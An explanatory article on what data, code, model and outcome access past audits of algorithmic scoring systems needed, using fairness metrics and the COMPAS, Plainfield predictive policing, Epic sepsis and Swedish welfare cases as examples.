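# What level of system access past audits of deployed scoring algorithms required

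## What can an auditor have access to, and what kinds of findings are there?

A scoring system is any software that gives each person a number or category that someone then uses to decide how to treat that person. A court may consult a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, a welfare office may use one to choose which claims to investigate, and an employer may use one to shortlist applicants. Over the past decade or so, journalists, academics and regulators have audited such systems, meaning that someone other than the developer has systematically examined how a system behaves or how its makers built it.

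Auditors seldom get everything they ask for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the usual reasons: owners want to protect trade secrets, the files contain private and sensitive data, and auditors have limited money and expertise. So it matters which materials a given finding depends on, which is easier to see after following a system from its first data to its last decision.

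### From past cases to a decision

Take an invented welfare office that wants to know which benefit claims contain errors.

1. The developer collects past cases, say 10,000 claims that caseworkers checked in earlier years, with each claimant's age, household and income. An auditor could ask for these training data, or for documents describing where they came from.
2. Each past case carries a label, the answer that the model will learn to predict: "error" or "no error". Somebody chose that label, and caseworkers produced the answers by investigating some people and leaving others alone. The labels come with the training data. The reasons for the choice sit in documents or in the memories of staff, whom an auditor could interview.
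3. A program cleans the data and trains the model, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The text of that program is source code, which an auditor could read.
4. Training produces a model file, which holds those numbers (the weights). An auditor with a copy, and the software to run it, can compute scores independently.
5. In daily use the system takes in a new claimant's details and returns a score. Query access lets an auditor submit invented claimants and look at the results. Recorded scores show what real claimants received.
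6. A threshold turns the score into a category; the office might flag every claim above 0.7. The threshold may be in the source code or in a manual, and a manager can often change it without touching the model.
7. A caseworker sees the flag and decides what to do. Case files, system logs and interviews bear on this step.
8. Later the investigation confirms an error or fails to. Outcome records hold that result.

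Some systems skip the first three steps because officials wrote the scoring formula by hand. For these systems, the manual or source code contains the whole model.

In its checklist for auditing algorithms, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) groups this sequence into three stages (training, operation, and the decision with its impact) and notes that a different organisation may control each. A vendor may keep the model, a welfare office the scores, and a court or tax authority the outcomes, so even a cooperative organisation may be unable to supply all three.

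Data on protected attributes, such as race or sex, do not belong to any particular step, and often nobody has them. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe in *Access Denied* that computer scientists who study fairness often assume these data are available, which suits public benchmark datasets better than real audits. Auditors are not always allowed to infer the missing data. New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools requires audits that compare groups, but Cen and Alur explain that its rules bar auditors from using an inferred race or sex when an applicant has not reported their own.

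### What each kind of material can show

If one group barely appears in the training data, an auditor has reason to worry about how the model treats that group. But the same data can produce many different models, depending on choices made in training, so Cen and Alur consider it often impossible to establish a system's behaviour from its training data alone. They say much the same of the training procedure and of the model's "skeleton", its structure without the learned numbers.

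These materials are better at showing what developers were trying to do. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who had read the formula early might have made the company justify it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, likewise recommends code audits for learning the intentions behind an algorithm and, in machine learning, the training objective.

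From the trained model, an auditor can determine what the deployed system does with a given input, but not why anyone built it that way. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares query access to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the full model can also inspect every component.

Documents cover the widest range of topics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists examples for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many would also apply to a welfare office, including system logs, internal reports, board minutes and approval emails. But an auditor who has only documents cannot check whether they are true.

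### Why more access is not a ladder

Writers on auditing often rank access from low to high. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) puts "white-box" access, in which the auditor can examine every component, at the top and "black-box" access at the bottom. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, adapt a similar scale, on which each level adds tools to those of the level below. They make an exception for documents, which an auditor may lack even at the higher levels.

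Access to a model's weights gives an auditor strictly more than query access, because the auditor can use them to compute the model's internal probabilities, and from those its outputs. But this ranking does not extend to findings that depend on outcomes. An auditor who has the welfare office's model file can score any claimant but cannot tell how often the flags were wrong, because the file does not record what the investigations found. Someone with a spreadsheet of old scores and investigation results can calculate that without seeing the model. In hiring, some outcome data does not exist, because nobody can know whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, as Hartmann and colleagues note. Cen and Alur conclude that "no form of access is uniformly better than its alternatives".

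*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into categories that many later writers use. With black-box access, auditors can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access gives them full access to the system, including its weights and internal computations and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people developed and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. The paper also describes grey-box access, a partial view of the internals, and "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

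The third category is useful because it separates code and data from the scale between black-box and white-box access. But it was designed for AI models, and recorded scores and outcome records don't fit it well. An auditor reading old scores did not choose the inputs, and a court's arrest records are not part of the system's development. Authors also define the terms differently. Casper and colleagues put source code and training data outside the box. Cen and Alur count source code as white-box but usually not training data, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts training data as white-box. Because "the auditors had white-box access" can describe quite different sets of materials, it is safer to name each material.

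### Kinds of findings

Most findings from audits of scoring systems fall into seven kinds. The right-hand column lists materials that can be enough to reach each kind of finding, if they are complete and accurate.

| Finding | What the auditor asks | Materials that can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal selection | Does the system flag one group more often than another? | Recorded scores and group membership |
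| Unequal errors | Does it make more mistakes about one group? | Recorded scores, outcome records and group membership |
| Effect of one attribute | Does the score change when this attribute changes and the rest stays fixed? | Query access or the model file |
| Programming fault | Does the program do something its authors did not intend? | Source code, or test results set against a written specification |
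| Bad choice of label | Does the label stand for what the owner really wants to predict? | A document naming the label, and data on the thing of real interest |
| Broken promise about procedure | Did the owner do what it said it would do? | The promise, and logs, documents or interviews |
| Poor accuracy | How often is the prediction right? | Recorded scores and outcome records |

Unequal selection and the effect of one attribute are easily confused, but an audit can correctly find the first without the second. Suppose the welfare office removes nationality from its model but keeps postcode, and immigrants live mostly in a few districts. An auditor who changes only the nationality of an invented claimant will see no change in the score, because the model never receives that detail. The office may still flag immigrants twice as often as other claimants because of their postcodes.

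In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the most useful kind of access depends on what an auditor is trying to find. They trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models and built automated auditors to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. When the auditing program was reasonably large, raising the number of queries within a range of 4 to 100 cut the typical error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can run from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

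In a second experiment, the auditors had to catch a dishonest owner who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made, and auditors did better the more of the model's internals they saw. The models were tiny, with five inputs each and synthetic data, so the exact figures will not carry over to a real welfare system, though the contrast between the two tasks probably will.

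### Measuring unequal treatment

Most disputes over unequal selection and unequal errors concern four fractions. In an invented example, the welfare office scores 200 people, 100 in each of two groups, and later learns whose claims contained an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, claim had an error (true positives, TP) | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, no error (false positives, FP) | 20 | 8 |
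| Not flagged, claim had an error (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, no error (true negatives, TN) | 30 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group that the system flags | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate: among people without an error, the share wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |
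| False negative rate: among people with an error, the share the system missed | FN / (FN + TP) | 20/50 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Precision: among flagged people, the share who did have an error | TP / (TP + FP) | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

A critic of this system would point out that an honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly investigated as one in group B. The office could reply that 60% of flags are correct in each group, and that the system misses the same share of errors in both. Both are correct, because the groups differ in how many claims contained errors (50 in group A and 20 in group B). The table does not show whether that difference reflects the claimants or the way caseworkers looked for errors.

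Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that were right, is 60% in group A and 84% in group B. The group B figure is only four percentage points higher than the 80% an office would have achieved by flagging nobody in that group.

The gap that Goyal and colleagues estimated is, for a system that only answers yes or no, the difference between two selection rates:

gap = | E[f(x) | group A] − E[f(x) | group B] |

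Here f(x) is 1 if the system flags person x and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over the group. In the example, the gap is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

The outcome data an auditor needs depends on the measure. Selection rates require none, and precision requires outcomes only for the people the system flagged. The two error rates require outcomes for everyone, including the people the system passed over, and audits often stall because those outcomes are missing. For example, an office that investigates only flagged claims can calculate the system's precision but not its false positive rate.

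### Would less have been enough?

We can ask about any finished audit what materials the auditors had, which ones they used to reach their finding, and whether less access would have been enough. The least access needed is the smallest set of materials from which the auditors could have reached the same finding.

Suppose auditors of the welfare office obtained the source code, training data, model file and a year of recorded scores, and reported that the office flagged half of group A and a fifth of group B. That finding used only the recorded scores and group labels. The auditors could have calculated the same percentages from the number of people in each group and the number flagged, and the four counts in the table are enough to calculate every measure above. Zaccour and colleagues treat such aggregate statistics as a separate level of data access, alongside individual records with the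 model's outputs and individual records without them. However, an auditor who receives only totals has to trust whoever did the counting.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk AI system, where relevant and limited to what their tasks require. To see the source code, they must make a reasoned request and show that they need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements. They must also have exhausted tests based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

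The third question looks easier in hindsight than it is. Auditors who already know what they are looking for can often prove it with very little access, but they may have needed much more to find it. For example, a fault that took months of reading code to find might then take only one well-chosen query to demonstrate. Casper and colleagues make this point about outside-the-box material, which gives auditors clues about where to test.

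How much access is enough also depends on who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor must prove otherwise, and the owner gains by handing over as little as possible. If the law presumes that it doesn't comply, the owner has a reason to grant access. The same spreadsheet of scores could be too little evidence under the first presumption but enough under the second to require an answer from the owner.

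## What did the COMPAS recidivism audit show from scores and court records?

COMPAS is a commercial scoring system that courts and jails across the United States use to estimate the risk that a person will commit another crime (recidivism). Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. The software turns each defendant's questionnaire answers into several scores from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

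The reporters reached that conclusion without source code, weights, training data or query access. Northpointe declined to share its calculations, which it regarded as proprietary, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The reporters had two years of recorded scores, public court and jail records, and some of the company's documents, including a practitioner's guide and a validation study.

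### From a records request to 7,214 people

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined Broward County, Florida, because the county is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. Through a records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It dropped assessments from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

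These files held scores but no outcomes, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They matched records to scores by first name, last name and date of birth. A misspelt name could attach one person's arrests to another person's score, and the reporters found such errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases (3.75%). Errors at that rate could explain only a small part of the racial gaps they reported.

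The reporters also had to define recidivism. Northpointe's guide described the score as a prediction of a new offence within two years, so they looked for a new offence in that period that led to a jail booking. They excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. Using the company's own definition left it less room to object, but an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the outcome records will contain that difference, and even full access to the software would not remove it.

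The last step was to drop people without two years of follow-up, which left 7,214.

### What the error rates showed

COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters grouped medium and high together as "higher risk" because Northpointe told users in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. Their counts for the two largest groups follow.

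| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

These eight counts give every measure in the dispute that followed.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
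| Share with a new arrest | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 2,174/3,696 = 58.8% | 854/2,454 = 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.85% | 349/1,488 = 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 27.99% | 461/966 = 47.72% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

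The choice of cut-off did not create the gap. When the reporters counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 16% and 5%, a larger ratio than before. A separate COMPAS score for violent crime showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% and 18%. That score was also much less precise, since only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence.

### Northpointe's reply

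Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, which mainly objected that the reporters had neglected the base rate, the share of each group with a new arrest. The company preferred to evaluate the system by its precision, which was similar for the two groups, so a judge could interpret a higher-risk label in much the same way for either.

As in the example of the welfare office, both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data to show why they could not both have what they wanted. Write p for the base rate, PPV for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Three facts follow from the definitions:

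- for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones;
- correct flags make up a share 1 − FNR of the people with a new arrest;
- for each person without a new arrest there are p/(1 − p) people with one.

Multiplying them gives the number of wrong flags per person without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants, as in the table, and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants.

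If COMPAS's precision and false negative rate had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.275, still 17 percentage points below the rate for Black defendants. The difference between the two groups' base rates of recidivism is enough to produce that gap.

Equalising the error rates instead would make precision unequal. If both groups had the error rates of the whole sample (32% false positives and 37% false negatives), a higher-risk label would be correct about 67% of the time for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. A system that produces any false positives cannot equalise precision and both error rates across groups with different base rates.

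ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* put forward another measure, the likelihood ratio, as a way around base rates. It divides the share of people with a new arrest whom the system flagged by the share it flagged among everyone else. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The reporters took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but their own precision figures show the opposite. The likelihood ratio measures how far a label should move an estimate away from the group's base rate, and white defendants started from a lower one. Nor does it escape Chouldechova's identity, which can be rearranged as

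likelihood ratio = PPV/(1 − PPV) × (1 − p)/p

If two groups have equal precision and different base rates, their likelihood ratios have to differ too.

The two sides agreed on what COMPAS had done but disagreed about which measure of fairness matters, so the source code would not have settled the argument. Which measure matters depends partly on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova works through a simple policy in which everyone with a higher-risk label gets a longer sentence. If the sentences are 12 months and 6 months, then among people who would have had no new arrest, Black defendants would serve on average 6 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), or about 1.3 months, more than white defendants. Where a high score brings help instead of punishment, a false positive does much less harm and false negatives may matter more. Records of what judges did after seeing the scores would be better evidence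 of harm than the model's weights.

### Why the scores differed

The error rates do not show why Black defendants received higher scores. They may have been younger or had longer criminal records, and COMPAS may have weighed both factors.

ProPublica used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a higher-risk label change with one factor while the others stay fixed. The regression covered 6,172 people and included race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and any later arrest. For a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, the published coefficients give an 18% chance of a higher-risk label if he is white and 26% if he is Black. This difference is the basis for the claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

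A regression like this can adjust only for what the auditors have recorded, and only in the form they enter it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that this regression handled age incorrectly. They tried to rebuild part of COMPAS from ProPublica's data and additional probation records, starting from a formula in the company's documentation. The formula calculated the violence score as a weighted sum of five items: current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales built from the questionnaire. Higher ages lowered the score, and higher subscale values raised it.

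Rudin and colleagues tested whether the formula was a plain weighted sum without access to the software. At any given age, the lowest possible score should belong to someone just arrested for the first time, with nothing else on their record. If the formula is a plain weighted sum, a plot of these lowest scores against age should be a straight line. They plotted the scores from before their conversion to the 1-to-10 scale and found that the lower edge was bent. They estimated that each extra year of age lowered the general recidivism score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

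They then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race as an input. Including race improved the predictions only slightly, reducing the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506 in their most accurate model of the general score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica had been misled by assuming a linear effect of age.

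That last criticism does not fully apply to the regression ProPublica published, which sorts people into three age brackets, but a weaker version holds. The middle bracket groups 26-year-olds with 44-year-olds, although their scores differ by about 0.7 on the reconstructed curve. If the Black defendants in that bracket were younger on average, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

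Rudin and colleagues made their reconstruction without any of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained, so data they lacked may have accounted for much of the score. They describe their results as hypotheses that only the designers of COMPAS could verify.

The company, equivant, disputed outsiders' accounts of COMPAS but did not disclose the full calculation in its replies. Critics often wrote that COMPAS used 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this a serious error, because most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues' own list of the items behind the two recidivism scores supports the company on this point, since it totals at most 40 items.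 On age, equivant later objected that the published formula was only an informal description. Rudin and colleagues replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that it was an equation, and asked whether the real one contained undisclosed transformations of age.

Query access would have answered the question about age directly. An auditor could take one defendant's answers, change the age a year at a time from 20 to 60, and record each score. To explain the racial gap, the auditor would also need the answers that real defendants gave. With both, the auditor could calculate how much of the gap came from prior arrests, from age, and from questions such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

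The same materials would help with individual mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious criminal histories who had the lowest possible score for violence. They suspected wrong or missing data but could not check. They also describe a prisoner who noticed an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board denied him parole. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

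### The mistake in ProPublica's data

ProPublica published its data and calculations, and researchers have used them heavily since. For three years, no researcher reported a basic mistake in how the reporters had assembled the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the number of people who took the COMPAS assessment each week.

The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and did not belong in the two-year data. But the reporters kept anyone with either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. The dataset therefore included the 998 people assessed after 1 April 2014 who had a new arrest and left out those who did not.

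Removing the 998 people lowers the overall share with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%, and it affects some of the disputed measures more than others.

| Measure | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
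| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake did not change ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the mistake affected none of them. The correction lowered precision, the measure Northpointe relied on, for both groups and widened the difference between them from four points to six. Northpointe had used the same data in its critique and, as Barenstein points out, also missed the mistake.

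Northpointe did catch a smaller error. ProPublica conceded that four of the 10,985 people in one of its analyses had overlapping time periods, which did not change the results. Outsiders could make both corrections because the auditors had released their material. Nobody outside the company can run a similar check on the data behind COMPAS itself, though Barenstein thinks those data are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

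### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Recorded outputs and public records have also been enough to measure the accuracy of other systems. Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, sold software that gave police departments daily predictions of where and when particular crimes would occur. The software scored places instead of people, but auditing it posed a similar problem. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested the predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people.

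The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, found Geolitica's predictions for 38 jurisdictions on an unsecured server. In 2021 it used them to show that the software disproportionately sent officers to low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Accuracy was harder to judge, because Geolitica maintained that a patrol at a predicted location deters crime. If an officer went there and no crime occurred, the prediction might have been wrong or the patrol might have prevented a crime. The reporters therefore needed to know where officers had gone, and only Plainfield supplied enough patrol data.

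According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), even those data looked unusable at first, because they showed so few visits to predicted locations that the reporters assumed the file was incomplete. The reporters could treat the low number as real once police officials explained that the department had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols.

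Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield. The reporters removed the 129 that coincided with a patrol and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports obtained from the police. They counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened inside a box 600 feet on each side during the predicted shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. The company's own boxes were slightly under 500 feet on each side, so the larger box made the test more lenient.

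Fewer than 1 in 200 predictions were correct. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions matched a reported crime (0.6%), and for burglary 0.1% did. The software predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered, or 10%.

The success rate was low partly because the software made so many predictions. Plainfield had only 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in the period, so the rate would have been about 2.4% even if each had matched one prediction. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A proper test of that comparison would need a baseline, such as the same number of boxes placed at random or on the previous year's trouble spots. An auditor could build one from the crime reports, again without the model. Unreported crimes are a harder problem, because neither the auditors nor Geolitica had any record of them.

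### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, sells a model that recalculates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random scores would give 0.5.

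In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's recorded scores with patient records from 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, two thirds of all who developed it.

The scores and records were enough to reveal the shortfall, but explaining it required knowledge of how Epic had built the model. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities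 use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong, and much of the disagreement, as with COMPAS, was about what to measure.

Validations at other hospitals support the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays and reported an AUC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

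Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, again using recorded scores and patient records. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one in all four systems. False alarms remained common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

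The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients than Emory did. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to validate the model locally. A hospital can do this with its own scores and patient records.

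## What could welfare fraud investigations show with outcomes but no model, and with a model but no outcomes?

ProPublica could look up later arrests for every defendant in its COMPAS data. Welfare offices, however, investigate only a small share of claims, so nobody knows whether the rest were correct. Lighthouse Reports faced this problem in two countries. In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had the results of past welfare investigations but no part of the model that selected people for them. In Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, Lighthouse Reports (2023) had the model and the data behind it, but didn't have the investigation results.

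| Material | Sweden | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Results of investigations | Yes, for 6,129 people | No |
| Cases known to be a random sample | Yes, 1,047 | No |
| Personal characteristics | Five, each in a separate file | All the model's inputs, in one file |
| List of input variables | No | Yes, 315 |
| Code that trained the model | No | Yes |
| Model file | No | Yes |
| Training data | No | Yes, for 12,707 people, without labels |

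### How the reporters got the Swedish data

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays a benefit to parents who miss work to care for a sick child. It scored applicants with a machine learning model and automatically opened investigations into those with the highest scores. The reporters first asked about the agency's scoring systems in October 2021. Over the next three years, the agency rejected nearly all their requests and would not even disclose how many people a model had flagged. As a test, the reporters asked for figures it had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused, saying they were confidential.

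The agency's independent supervisor, the ISF, examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how the reporters requested the data behind the ISF's report. The ISF released the same dataset that the agency had withheld.

The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, and recorded whether caseworkers found a mistake in each application. It came in five versions, each giving one characteristic of the person: sex, income, education, birth abroad, or foreign background (birth abroad or two parents born abroad). Nobody could link a person's row in one version to their row in another, so the reporters could compare women with men but not examine women with a foreign background.

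### Why 1,047 random cases mattered

The model had picked 5,082 of these people, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. From the model's picks alone, the reporters could have calculated only its precision. If women made most of the mistakes among those picks, women may make more mistakes, or the model may select more women for investigation.

A random sample avoids this problem because every applicant has the same chance of being in it. It gives an estimate of each group's share of all applicants and, if caseworkers check everyone equally thoroughly, of how often people in that group make mistakes. The reporters used both estimates to fill in the missing counts. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so about 429,614 of that year's 977,730 applicants were men and 548,116 were women.

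For each group, write N for the estimated number of applicants, m for the share of the random sample with a mistake, F for the number the model flagged, and W for the number it flagged wrongly. The missing counts are then:

- applicants without a mistake = N × (1 − m)
- mistakes the model missed = N × m − (F − W)

Dividing W by the first count gives the false positive rate.

The figures in the next table are ratios. A value of 2 means that the rate for the group named first was twice the rate for the comparison group.

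| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

In three of the four rows, the agency and its critics could repeat the dispute over COMPAS. For example, critics could point out that the model flagged honest people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as honest people with a Swedish background. The agency could respond that a flag was more likely to be right when the person had a foreign background.

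The agency can't make the same reply about the comparison of women and men. The model flagged women more often, wrongly flagged honest women more often, and was less precise about them, although women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. Chance is unlikely to explain this. The random sample contained about 460 men and 587 women. If about a fifth of each group made a mistake, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly five percentage points. To justify flagging women 1.5 times as often, the true rates would have to be something like 24% for women and 16% for men, a gap of eight points. An earlier randomised study, *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), estimated that overuse of the same benefit made up 19% of women's total use and 28% of men's.

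The model flagged about one applicant in 190, so an honest applicant's chance of being wrongly flagged that year was well under 1%. It also missed almost everyone who had made a mistake. If a fifth of applicants made one, or nearly 200,000, even 5,082 correct flags would have caught less than 3% of them. The false negative rate therefore depends mostly on how many people the agency had the staff to investigate, so it is a poor guide to the model's quality.

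A much smaller release would have been enough to calculate all these ratios. For each of the five characteristics, the reporters compared two groups, and for each group they needed four counts: people flagged with a mistake, people flagged without one, people in the random sample with a mistake, and people in the random sample without one. That makes 40 numbers, none of them about an identifiable person. Full records with all the characteristics together would also have let the reporters analyze combinations of characteristics, which the five separate files ruled out.

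Outcome records alone could not have explained the pattern. The agency refused to release the variables, so the reporters could not tell whether the model used sex directly or something that differs between women and men, such as working hours.

### The agency's own test, and what counts as fraud

The agency had designed a fairness procedure after the ISF's criticism but refused to release any results from it. The reporters obtained a document describing the procedure and applied it to the 2017 data.

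The procedure first compares a group's share of the model's flags with its share of the random sample. A group fails if the first share is at least double or at most half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. For a group that fails, the agency checks whether its share of correct flags is within 10 points of its share of all flags. If the group also fails this check, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can still use the model.

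Only people with higher education failed the first check, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. The model would have gone into use unchanged. The document set the limits, and the outcome records showed that they were very loose. Men could fall from 44% of applicants to just over 22% of those flagged, leaving about three and a half women for every man, and the model would still pass.

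The records did not show whether mistakes were intentional, because caseworkers had not established this. The agency nevertheless estimated that parents defrauded it of 800 million kronor a year (about €69 million). It reached this figure by checking a random sample of applications and counting two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, but would not explain why it had chosen two. That rule classified nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent. A cut-off of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6%.

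Court figures are much lower, though they don't establish how common fraud is. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 166 ended in convictions and 83 in plea bargains.

### The agency's defences

The agency did not dispute the reporters' calculations. Anders Viseth, the official in charge of the algorithm, argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that people entitled to a benefit receive it whether or not the system flagged them.

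But the agency delays payments while it investigates, and the reporters interviewed parents left without money for basic needs. According to Amnesty International, investigators can go through a person's social media accounts, request data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. The reporters also asked why the agency had an equal-treatment procedure if it saw no disadvantage in being investigated, and the agency answered only that having one was "appropriate". A human decision at the end may well prevent a wrongful refusal, but it comes after the delay and the intrusion. To measure that harm, an auditor would need records of how long each investigation held up payment.

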